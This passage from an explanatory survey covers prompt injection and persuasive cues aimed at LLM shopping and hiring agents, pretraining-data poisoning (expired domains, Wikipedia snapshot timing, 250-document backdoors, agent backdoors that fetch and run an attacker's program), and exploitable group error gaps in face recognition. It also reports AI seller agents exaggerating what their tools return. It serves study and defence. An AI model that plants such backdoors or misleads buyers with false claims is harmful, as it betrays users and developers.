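A cue that any seller can write becomes less useful to each seller as more of them use it. Chu and Hou again used sets of ten products, and gave authority wording to one, three, six or all nine of the unknown brands. The known brand's share of recommendations fell from 100 to 20 per cent when one unknown brand used the wording, but rose to 55, 75 and 94 per cent when three, six and nine did. When all nine used it, each received less than 1 per cent of recommendations on average, compared with 80 per cent for a brand that used it alone. Yet no brand could safely drop the wording, because unknown brands without it received none of the 1,414 recommendations made while a rival was using it.

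In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked two models to rank ten equally experienced job applicants after adding one sentence of general praise to a single résumé. The sentence raised that applicant by an average of 4.2 places with DeepSeek-V3.2, but only 0.6 with GPT-4o-mini. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the advantage almost disappeared when eight of the ten résumés contained the sentence.

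### Sellers and platforms exploiting the same biases

Sellers control the descriptions, but the platform controls the order of the products and any badges on them. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) measured how much such features affect a shopping agent's choices. In one test, an "overall pick" badge multiplied a product's odds of being chosen by about nine, while a "sponsored" label lowered them by about a fifth.

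Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated a market in which a platform and six sellers learn by trial and error what earns them money. A formula stands in for the shopping agent. The agent's attraction to product $i$ is

$$U_i = 0.15\,q_i - 0.30\,p_i + B_i$$

where $q_i$ is quality, $p_i$ is price and $B_i$ adds up the effects of position, badges, persuasive wording and decoys. The agent chooses higher-scoring products more often, though not always. Being listed first adds 1.30 to the score, far more than any difference in quality and price between the products.

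The outcome measured is consumer surplus, the quality of the chosen product minus its price. When the platform ranked by quality and sellers described their products plainly, surplus averaged 0.303.

| Who learns to exploit the agent | Consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.303 | |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% |

The platform and the sellers never communicate, but together they do more harm than their separate effects would suggest. Affonso attributes this to the platform acting as a gatekeeper. Persuasive wording works best near the top of the list, so it helps good products if the platform ranks by quality and poor ones if they can buy the top places. In a further test, the sellers' persuasion benefited consumers until the ranking depended on payments alone.

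The gatekeeper argument is plausible, but the percentages depend heavily on the formula. An agent with no biases would choose almost at random, because its weights on quality and price are very small. With the published prices and qualities, the formula gives consumers using such an agent a surplus of only about 0.14, which is less than they get under joint exploitation. The biases therefore help consumers as long as the ranking is honest, and the 37 per cent loss measures the effect of making it dishonest. The platform-only result is also hard to interpret. The simulated platform earns money only from sellers' bids, and sellers never bid in that condition, so the published formula gives the platform no profit to learn from.

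### Do these results show bias?

Tang, Zhang and colleagues repeated the recruitment test on GPT-4o with rivals who met only one of the three requirements instead of two. Accuracy stayed at 98 per cent or above with every cue, including the direct command. An accuracy of 57 per cent therefore does not mean that an assistant chooses wrongly 43 per cent of the time in ordinary use.

When two products are exactly tied, almost anything can decide a model's choice, so a test at equal prices can make a weak cue look strong. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) gave GPT-4o pairs of matched products and added a sentence to one of them. When the prices were equal, GPT-4o chose the product with the sentence almost every time, even if the sentence was a neutral fact. They then raised that product's price until GPT-4o chose it only half the time. The neutral fact offset a price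 increase of 2 per cent and a claim of scarcity offset 1.6 per cent, but an expert recommendation offset 20 per cent.

Near ties occur in practice, since shops sell many interchangeable products and many applicants fall close to the cut-off for an interview. The user loses little from a wrong choice between similar options, but the rejected applicant may miss out on a job. A cue can also affect the ranking when candidates clearly differ in quality. In a pool where half the candidates had ten years' experience and half had five, DeepSeek-V3.2 moved a less experienced candidate up three places on average when Baxi and colleagues added the sentence of praise.

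True endorsements are legitimate evidence, which makes the problem harder. An endorsement's weight should depend on how much more common it is among good products than bad ones. If 60 per cent of good products and 20 per cent of bad ones carry a certificate, the certificate should triple the odds that a product is good. If every seller can claim the certificate without having earned it, the claim should carry no weight. A model that favours a product because of an invented clinical trial may be giving the trial the weight a real one would deserve, and its mistake is to treat an unchecked claim as verified.

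Some of the BiasRecBench results are open to this objection. One recruitment cue gave the weaker candidate an elite degree and a senior job at a famous company, which bear directly on education and experience, two of the three requirements. The model had no way to detect that these claims were false. Even a preference for known brands may be sensible when a shopper has no other basis for choosing, since a brand's reputation can contain information that the listing lacks.

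The paper-review result is better evidence of bias, because many conferences have decided that affiliation should not count, and so they hide authors' names from reviewers. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) cites studies in which human reviewers who could see the names favoured famous authors and top universities, and other studies in which language models did the same.

The clearest evidence comes from tests that change the presentation but not the information. Buecheler and colleagues described one product by the share of buyers who keep it and its rival by the share who return it, using figures that meant the same thing. GPT-4o would accept a price 22 per cent higher for the product with the positive wording. Llama 3.3 70B showed no such preference, so not every model has this bias. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*,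 found that open models changed their decisions when a resume presented the same qualifications differently, which means an applicant could exploit the bias without lying.

### Persuasion, bias exploitation and prompt injection

Researchers draw the line between exploiting a model's bias and injecting a command in different places. Baxi and colleagues use "prompt injection" for both their sentence of praise and a command to rank the candidate first. Tang, Zhang and colleagues count commands as a type of bias. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market for AI agents, tests fake credentials, invented popularity, frightening claims about competitors and hidden commands as one series of manipulation strategies.

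OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* limits the term "prompt injection" to malicious instructions from a third party, which includes a command hidden in a résumé but not a boast. The distinction is useful because the two exploit different weaknesses. A command works if the model obeys text it should only be evaluating, whereas a boast works if the model gives it too much weight as evidence.

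BiasRecBench suggests that a model can get better at resisting commands without getting better at resisting claims of authority. In shopping, a command cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 86.5 to 40.5 per cent but slightly raised the newer Gemini 3 Pro's. Claims of authority lowered the two models' accuracy by similar amounts, 10 and 9 points.

Persuasion becomes an attack on integrity when it leads the model to a choice that fails the user's objective and suits the seller's. This gives four cases:

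| What the seller adds | Is it an attack? | What would stop it working |
|---|---|---|
| A true and relevant fact | No, even if it wins the sale | Nothing should |
| A false but relevant fact | Yes, by deception | Checking the claim |
| Wording or facts that should not matter | Yes, if it changes the right choice | A less biased model, or removing the text |
| A command to the model | Yes, by prompt injection | Keeping the user's instructions separate from the seller's text |

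Chu and Hou distinguish actual certifications and trials from invented ones, and place vague phrases such as "clinically proven" in a grey area between them. Real listings can fall in this grey area. A vague phrase might be true, and advertisers already use such language on people.

The boundary with prompt injection is also becoming less clear. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, with a believable story around the instruction. A filter then has to detect a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI therefore limits what a deceived agent can do, for example by requiring the user's confirmation before the agent sends private information to someone else. Such limits work less well when the attacker only wants to be chosen, because the user has authorised the agent to choose.

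### Newer models and possible defences

Tests of models from the second half of 2026 suggest that empty persuasion has become much less effective than false facts. In *The Follow-Up Effect*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied models that approve or reject requests such as refunds and insurance claims. Each model received written criteria, a sheet of verified facts and a customer's note that the system labelled as unverified. Every test request lacked one required item, so the correct decision was to reject it.

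Arguments, emotional appeals and insults raised wrong approvals by at most 3 percentage points. A false claim that filled the gap raised them by 6 to 22 points in models that answered without step-by-step reasoning. GPT-6.1-Sol approved none of the requests, but it had helped to select them, which may have favoured it. In most of the other models, the same false claim raised wrong approvals by up to 43 points more when it came in a separate message than when it was in the original request. Moving a claim to a separate message doesn't make it more likely to be true, so this part of the effect is a bias.

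Warnings help, but they can also cause wrong rejections. Yao and colleagues told the models that everything the customer writes is unverified. For three of the four model families, this cut wrong approvals of follow-up messages after a rejection to about 5 per cent or less. It also made one model, Claude Haiku 5.5, more likely to reject requests whose verified facts included the required item. In BiasRecBench, claims of authority in paper review lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10 points without a general warning and by 3.5 points with one. Claims of popularity in shopping lowered it by 19.5 points without the warning and by 8.5 points with it.

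A model can't learn from a warning which claims are true. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) created a market of real data-collection tools. AI seller agents wrote the tools' descriptions, and other agents, running on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, chose between the tools. The sellers' only instruction was to get their tools selected more often. With all five seller models, the descriptions came to promise data that the tools mostly failed to return.

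Four of the seller models exaggerated only mildly, and the buyers chose about as well as before. Gemini 3.8 Flash exaggerated so much, and copied successful rivals so closely, that the tools' descriptions became almost indistinguishable. The buyers then chose the first tool in the list 61 to 79 per cent of the time. The share of questions about Amazon products that their chosen tools could answer fell from 89 to about 30 per cent, close to the 28 per cent expected from random choice. A more careful reader would have done little better, since the buyers saw only the descriptions. Tang, Bai and colleagues suggest that platforms publish records of what each tool returns, but they did not test this.

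Another defence is to remove the persuasive text before the model reads it. In paper review this means hiding names and affiliations, which would block honest claims of prestige as well as false ones. *Prestige over merit* (2025) notes that human reviewers often recognise senior authors anyway. Baxi and colleagues recommend relying less on free-form self-promotion in résumés and looking more closely at candidates near the cut-off. In shopping, the user can ask for a narrower comparison. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a short request for a table defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models.

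Narrowing the comparison can also discard useful information. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, the badge multiplied a product's odds of being chosen by about nine, but by only 1.3 when the agent was told to ignore position and prioritise price. The same instruction cut the weight the agent gave to customer ratings by three quarters, which would not suit a shopper who cares about quality.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues also retrained two small models on 50 recruitment examples that explained why the best candidate was better and why the cue did not matter. When a claim of authority was present, accuracy rose from 68 to 76 per cent for one model and from 69 to 77 per cent for the other. The researchers warn that an attacker could use similar training to make a model favour the cue instead.

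## Poisoned pretraining data in large language models

Developers pretrain language models largely on web text, which anyone can publish. A seller who can't normally retrain somebody else's shopping assistant may therefore be able to plant a preference in the underlying model before the assistant exists. Whether this is practical depends on how easily planted text gets into the training data and how much of it is needed to change the model's behaviour.

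### How web text becomes training data

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of a text, and the largest models are trained on trillions of tokens, far more than anyone could read. Developers get many of these tokens from bulk copies of web pages, such as those Common Crawl publishes, and add smaller collections that they trust more, such as Wikipedia. They then remove duplicates, filter out text that looks toxic or badly written, and decide how much of each source to use.

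An outsider can put text on their own website, edit Wikipedia, or comment on somebody else's page, but the text then has to survive crawling and filtering to reach the pretraining data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that earlier research mostly ignored this step. They studied public discussion sections, which let an attacker place text on many sites without owning any of them, and developed a method for estimating how much planted text would remain after crawling and filtering. They concluded that such comments are a possible way into pretraining data.

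The later training stages are harder for outsiders to reach because developers use much smaller datasets there and often check them by hand. However, contractors write some of that data, and an attacker might get a job as one of them.

### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Most early poisoning research assumed that the attacker could already alter the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could do so.

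One poisoning attack affected collections of captioned images. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of about 400 million web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the addresses belong to domains that have expired. Anyone can buy such a domain and serve different pictures to everybody who downloads the dataset afterwards. Carlini and colleagues estimated that controlling 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, would cost no more than $60 a year. They bought a few expired domains for each of ten datasets, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

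An attacker who buys a domain can replace the images it hosts but not their captions, so this is clean-label poisoning. In a simulation on a local copy of LAION-400M, researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent of the dataset, and trained a model on the result. In 60 per cent of trials, the model gave a chosen picture the wrong label that the attacker wanted.

An attacker could also poison training data through Wikipedia. Its editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia publishes twice a month. If an attacker changes a page just before it is copied into a snapshot, the change stays in that snapshot even after an editor corrects the live page. Pages were copied in a predictable order, and Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have got false edits into 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia. The median for the other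 languages they examined was 8.2 per cent. They made no edits to test this, and they acknowledge that bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

The remedy for the image datasets was to publish a cryptographic hash of every image, a short code that changes if the image does. Six of the ten datasets adopted this, and the most popular downloading program gained an option to check the hashes. But the check also rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing. In one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million of the original 3.3 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. At least three large datasets that appeared after the warning had no hashes.

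For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed visiting the pages in random order, or delaying each snapshot so that editors could correct it first. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50 to 90 per cent. Neither remedy helps much with an ordinary web crawl, which has no editors and no trusted original to compare with.

### Planting a preference or a false fact

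In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested what planted text could do once it was in the data. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters (weights) from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poison. They then turned the models into chatbots through the usual later stages of training. They tested each of four attacks on separate models.

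| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger? | Effect after chatbot training |
|---|---|---|
| Answering with gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of answers |
| Repeating private text from the prompt | Yes | Larger models leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| Preferring a chosen product or a false fact | No | More answers favoured the planted choice |

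The last attack is the most relevant to the comparison with bias. It covered 50 pairs of competing products and 50 factual comparisons, such as whether Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. For each pair, the poison contained 40 questions with the answer the attacker wanted, and the researchers kept 10 other questions for testing. An attack succeeded if the model gave the planted answer a higher probability than the opposite answer. Poisoned models did this consistently more often than clean ones, for both products and facts.

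This attack has no trigger, so it is targeted poisoning and affects every user who asks about the topic. A preference planted in pretraining would give a seller the advantage that the well-known skincare brand had over identical unknown ones, without the seller adding anything to the product's listing.

The experiment does not show that such a preference is easy to plant, though. The 4,000 poisoned questions filled 100 million tokens, so if a question and its answer take about 100 tokens, the model saw each exchange some 250 times. Zhang and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of poison, down to 0.0001 per cent, but only for the gibberish attack, which still clearly worked at 0.001 per cent. Their test of the preference compared the probabilities of two prepared answers, which are easier to shift than it is to get a chatbot to recommend the product in its own words.

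They argue that an attacker could poison 0.1 per cent of the training data. Wikipedia made up 4.3 per cent of the collection they used, so an attacker who altered 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia would control nearly 0.3 per cent of the whole. But this would mean vandalising a large part of Wikipedia at once, and somebody would surely notice.

### The experiment with 250 documents

If an attacker had to poison 0.1 per cent of the training data, the attack would become less practical as models grew, because larger models train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

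The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They normally used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, but also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

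A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, continued with the trigger and ended in random tokens. A model that learned the rule would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which describes how unpredictable a text is. If $p_i$ is the probability that a language model gives to the $i$-th of $N$ tokens, then

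$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the two sets of outputs. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. A text in which every token had a probability of one in 50 would have a perplexity of 50.

The rise exceeded 200 for every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. Models of every size learned the backdoor at about the same point in training, after seeing a similar number of poisoned documents.

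"Near-constant" is a fair description, within limits. The researchers tried only three quantities, so the number of poisoned samples needed lies between 100 and 250 for each model. It could differ between models by a factor of up to 2.5 without being detected, but the amount of clean text grew more than twentyfold over the same range of models.

### Why a count matters more than a percentage

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens. If the attack's success depended on this percentage, the attacker would need more documents for each larger model.

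| Model size | Training tokens | Documents needed at a fixed share of 0.0035% | Documents that worked | Their actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 250 | 250 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 830 | 250 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 2,900 | 250 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 5,400 | 250 | 0.00016% |

If poisoning the largest model had taken 0.1 per cent of its pretraining data, the rate Zhang and colleagues used, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of this length. One person could write 250 web pages, but writing 155,000 would take a sizeable operation.

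A constant count also reverses the effect of growth. As developers collect more of the web, an attacker has more places to publish and still needs only the same few hundred documents. A filter that catches 99 per cent of the poison would force the attacker to publish 25,000 documents instead of 250, which is a real obstacle, but adding more clean text would be no obstacle at all. (Nobody has confirmed this for the largest commercial models, which have many times more parameters than the biggest model in the experiment.)

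Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models offset the dilution because they learn more from each example. Another likely reason is that the trigger never appears in the clean text, so training on more clean documents does not teach the model a different response to it.

That second reason is also why the result may not carry over to false beliefs. Many ordinary documents contradict the claim that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest, and a bigger training set contains more of them. An attacker who wants a model to accept the claim has to outweigh those documents, so the number of poisoned documents needed might grow with the amount of true text on the topic. The experiment did not test this, because the planted behaviour was producing gibberish. Anthropic's summary limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors".

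In a second series of tests, Souly and colleagues tried a slightly subtler behaviour, teaching a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and resumed its pretraining from a halfway point. They varied the share of poison from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than the share. As in the first tests, though, nothing in the clean text contradicts what the model is taught to do after the trigger.

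### False medical claims

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection of text that developers have used to train language models, by replacing some of it with medical misinformation. Replacing 0.001 per cent of the training tokens was enough to make the resulting models more likely to repeat medical errors.

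The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the public benchmarks that developers routinely use for medical models. This may be because the misinformation concerned particular medical terms, and general benchmarks contain few questions about any of them.

Some parts of The Pile are more exposed to poisoning than others. According to the paper's supplementary material, most of the medical concepts in it come from PubMed's collections of research papers and abstracts, which an outsider can't simply edit. Names of specific medicines are among the rarest medical terms. If true text does compete with false text, a rarely mentioned drug would be an easier target than a common condition such as depression or stroke.

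The 0.001 per cent share is about six times the share that 250 documents made up in the largest model's data in the gibberish experiment. It also had a weaker effect, raising the rate of errors, whereas the gibberish attack made the output collapse. This fits the idea that planting false beliefs takes more poisoned data, but the two experiments used different models, data and measures, so their results don't give a reliable estimate of how much more.

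Alber and colleagues also tested a defence that checks the model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, without examining the training data. The graph stores known relationships between medical concepts, such as which drug treats which disease. A program extracts the relationships stated in an answer and flags any that the graph does not support. This method caught 91.9 per cent of harmful content. Its reported F1 score, which combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of flags that were right, was 85.7 per cent. This implies that about one flag in five was a false alarm.

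The check works the same way whether an attacker planted the error or the model learned it from an honest mistake on the web. But it is only as complete as the graph, so it may flag a correct finding that is too recent to be included.

### A trigger that users supply themselves

The most advanced of these demonstrations concerns agents, which act on a computer as well as writing text. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned only the pretraining data of three models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to train each model as an assistant that carries out requests by running commands. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program from the attacker's server. The attacker can replace that program at any time, so the backdoor stays useful without further changes to the model.

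One of the two triggers was a rare string, which the attacker has to place somewhere the agent will read it. The other was an ordinary file path containing the name of a particular company. Backdoor attackers normally have to control the input, but anyone working at that company might supply this trigger by mentioning such a path in a normal request.

Some of the poisoned documents were also sample conversations in which an assistant saw the trigger and ran the command, while others stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software update. The prose worked much better. The table shows how often it succeeded when it made up 0.1 per cent of the training tokens. Success means that the agent issued the harmful command in at least one of 32 attempts at the same request.

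| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file path | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

When poisoned with sample conversations, the largest model reached only 3.2 per cent for the file path and zero for the rare string. Hu and colleagues suggest that the conversations teach a habit of responding, which later training on clean conversations overwrites, while the prose teaches something more like a fact. This makes filtering the data harder, since a technical note is more difficult to spot than a conversation that ends in a suspicious command. The trigger also worked on file paths that had not appeared in the poison.

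Allowing 32 attempts per request makes the reported success rates higher than they would be with a single attempt. If every request had the same chance $p$ of setting off the command on one attempt, the reported rate would be $1 - (1-p)^{32}$, and a $p$ of only 8 per cent would produce a rate of 93 per cent. The true average chance per attempt must be at least about 8 per cent, and it is higher if the chance varies between requests. The 32-attempt rate is still the relevant one for an attacker who needs to get into one machine once.

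The poisoned agents did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks. Without the trigger, they issued the command in at most 0.06 per cent of attempts, so normal testing would probably not reveal the backdoor.

This attack needed far more poisoned documents than the gibberish attack. At 0.1 per cent, the training data contained about 500,000 of them. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts on the largest model, with the rare string as the trigger. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as in the gibberish experiment, the command appeared for 1.4 per cent of requests, compared with 20 per cent in the matching run at 0.1 per cent. An intermediate amount gave 0.8 per cent, so the results at these low levels are mostly noise. They did not test smaller amounts with the more effective file-path trigger.

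All three models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so extra poison can't explain why success rose with model size. Other evidence on size is mixed. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) cites an earlier study in which a model with 72 billion parameters learned hidden backdoors much more easily than one with 1.5 billion. Zhang and colleagues found that size had a clear effect only when the planted behaviour was leaking the prompt.

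### What later training removes

Souly and colleagues took models they had poisoned to switch to German when given a trigger, and trained them on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. In one test, clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Right after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German for phrases that only resembled the trigger, but it soon stopped, which would make the backdoor harder to find by accident.

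They then trained the model to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training. This reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero. The result seems to conflict with that of Hu and colleagues, whose backdoor survived three stages of clean training almost intact. For the file path in the largest model, the success rate was 92.0 per cent after the first stage and 92.7 per cent after the last.

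The two results are compatible if what matters is whether the later training addresses the planted behaviour. Answering German questions in English directly opposes a habit of switching to German. Learning to run ordinary commands does nothing to contradict a rule about one company's file paths. The results of Zhang and colleagues fit the same pattern. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and the backdoor for harmful requests was the one that disappeared, while gibberish, leaked prompts and planted preferences remained. (They offer another possible reason, which is that their models were too weak to learn the harmful behaviour properly.)

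If this explanation is right, developers can't count on routine chatbot training to remove a planted preference for a printer brand, because hardly any of that training is about printers.

### Poison in the later training data

An attacker with access to the fine-tuning data, like the one who poisoned a grader, may need even fewer examples. Souly and colleagues measured how many were needed with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model that customers could fine-tune on their own data. They trained it to answer in German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80 per cent, whether the full dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

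The researchers found a similar result when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to comply with harmful requests after a trigger and refuse them otherwise. The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the training settings. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, it rose from 20 to 90 when they made the model learn more slowly from each example.

The attack's success also depends on where the poison appears in the training data. When all of it came at the beginning of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success close to zero. Poison was most effective when spread evenly through the data, which is also how it would usually be distributed if the attacker couldn't control the order.

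### Demonstrations and real attacks

In all the experiments above, the researchers poisoned their own copies of the data and trained or fine-tuned models on them. None of them planted text on the live web and later found its effect in a commercial model. Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a complete attack, because they did not show that their backdoors would survive realistic later training.

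Carlini and colleagues looked for real cases of poisoning by searching two image datasets for domains that had changed hands and then begun to serve different pictures. In the first dataset they found one such domain, whose new owner was showing advertisements. In the second, LAION-400M, they checked a few thousand of the domains with altered images, and none looked malicious. As of 2023, they knew of no real attack on a training set of this size. However, attackers have repeatedly tried to poison Gmail's spam filter.

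The search gives only limited reassurance because it covered only image datasets and one method of attack, and its data ended in August 2022. Poisoned text would be harder to find because it doesn't have to replace anything and can look like any other page. Testing the finished model may not reveal the poisoning if the testers don't know the trigger.

Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several levels of poisoning, and check which ones remain at the end of training.

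## Models that treat groups of people unequally

When a model makes more mistakes about some groups of people than about others, an attacker can profit by choosing which inputs to submit. The attacker doesn't need to add anything to an input, such as a few strings or an endorsement, as most of the attackers described so far did. A poisoner can create this gap in error rates during training, or widen an existing one.

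### Unequal false match rates in face recognition

A face matcher compares two photographs, such as a passport picture and a live image of the traveller, and gives them a similarity score. The operator sets a threshold $t$, and the system treats any pair that reaches it as the same person. The false match rate for a group $g$ is the share of pairs of different people from that group that reach the threshold:

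$$\text{FMR}_g(t) = P(\text{score} \ge t \mid \text{two different people from } g)$$

An impostor without a disguise gets through at about this rate. Raising the threshold lowers it but makes the system reject more genuine users.

A raw score means little without its measured false match rate, which is the share of pairs of different people that score at least that high. In an example from recent NIST slides, a score of 0.41 from a 2025 algorithm is a strong match because its false match rate is below one in two million, while a score of 0.56 from a 2014 algorithm is a failed match because its rate is one in 500.

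The false match rate can also differ between groups at the same threshold. *FRTE Demographics*, a summary of NIST's continuing tests of face recognition, attributes this to higher scores for some groups, possibly because the training data contained too few people from those groups. Poor lighting and bad camera angles cause many failures to recognise the right person, but false matches occur even with excellent photographs, so a better camera won't remove them.

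NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall false match rate of 3 in 100,000. It then measures the rate for 50 groups, defined by region of birth, age and sex. Its table, last updated in March 2025, lists the best and worst groups for each algorithm and the ratio between their rates. In 2019, NIST found that most algorithms performed differently across groups.

The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* repeats one of NIST's examples, in which the false match rate (FMR) was 0.1 per cent for Black women, ten times the rate for white men. As an illustration, the last column below gives the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds, $1 - (1 - \text{FMR})^{100}$.

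| Group | False match rate | At least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% |
| Black men | 1 in 4,000 | 2.5% |
| Black women | 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% |

NIST's 2019 study found false match rates for people from East Africa up to 100 times the baseline. The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade group, replied that such rates are low in absolute terms, pointing out that nearly all comparisons between countries, outside Somalia, still gave rates below 1 per cent. That is a fair answer for a single check, but much less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. At a rate of 1 per cent, 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once 63 per cent of the time.

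The attempts are independent only if they involve different pairs of people. One impostor who shows the same face to the same passport a hundred times will mostly get the same result. The calculation better fits a system that searches a whole list, as at some aircraft gates, where an impostor succeeds by resembling anyone on it. NIST warns that group differences grow in such searches if both the list and the people being checked include the affected group, although some algorithms don't search by making separate comparisons.

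NIST compared ordinary photographs, so its figures measure the opportunity for an attack and don't show that anyone has carried one out. It paired people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, much as an impostor would choose a stolen passport whose holder looked similar. The impostor who benefits and the victim therefore usually both belong to the group with the high false match rate. An operator could raise the threshold until the group with the highest false match rate met the target, but the system would then turn away more genuine users.

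### Groups closer to the decision boundary

An attacker able to edit an input can exploit a different inequality. A classifier divides all possible inputs into regions, one for each answer, and the border between two regions is its decision boundary. The closer an input lies to the boundary, the smaller the change needed to push it across.

*Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "robustness bias" for cases where one group lies significantly closer to a model's decision boundary than the others. In its toy example, two classifiers both get every answer right, so a test of accuracy would not distinguish them. An attacker limited to changes of a certain size can flip the first classifier's answers for 70 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other, but can flip the second's for only 30 per cent of each group.

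They then examined image classifiers, including five common neural networks that estimated age from the photographs in UTKFace, a public collection of faces. With every network, pictures of Black people tended to be easier to push across the boundary and pictures of Asian people harder, which suggests that something in the data causes the difference. Pictures of other groups, such as people aged 15 to 25, were harder to push across with some networks than with others. Networks that were first trained on a general collection of images showed some of these differences after a single pass through the face data.

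Nobody can calculate the distance to the boundary exactly in a large network, so Nanda and colleagues estimated it. They checked their methods on a simple model where the exact distance is known. Two methods that search for the smallest successful change correctly identified whether a group was more or less robust than the rest in 83 per cent of cases. A third did so in only 67 per cent, while guessing would be right about half the time. The networks also predicted age rather than identity, a task that the researchers consider flawed.

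An attacker who uses this inequality still computes a separate change for each photograph, so the attack has no reusable cue. The attacker uses the group only to choose which photographs to start with.

### Gaps that accuracy does not show

An attacker can poison training data to disadvantage a group without making the model less accurate. In the following invented example, a lender's model judges 100 people from each of two groups, and half of each group is qualified for a loan.

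| | Qualified people approved | Unqualified people approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, before | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 80% |
| Group B, before | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 80% |
| Group A, after | 45 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 80% |
| Group B, after | 35 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 80% |

Accuracy stays at 80 per cent overall and within each group, because the poisoned model makes as many mistakes as before but now makes them in favour of group A. The usual fairness measures do register the change:

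- The statistical parity difference, also called the demographic parity difference, compares approval rates. It rises from 0 to 20 percentage points, since the model now approves 60 people from group A and 40 from group B.
- The disparate impact ratio divides the lower approval rate by the higher one. It falls from 1 to 0.67, and a US rule of thumb for employers treats anything below 0.8 as a warning sign.
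- The equal opportunity difference compares approval rates among qualified people only. These are now 90 and 70 per cent, a difference of 20 points.
- The equalised odds gap is the larger of two differences, one among qualified people and one among unqualified people. Both are 20 points here.

A small group can also lose accuracy without much effect on the average. If a group makes up 1 per cent of the population and the model's accuracy on it falls by 40 points, overall accuracy falls by only 0.4 points. A developer has to measure the right group to notice. (Whether such a gap is also a security violation is a separate question.)

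### Poisoning a fairness measure

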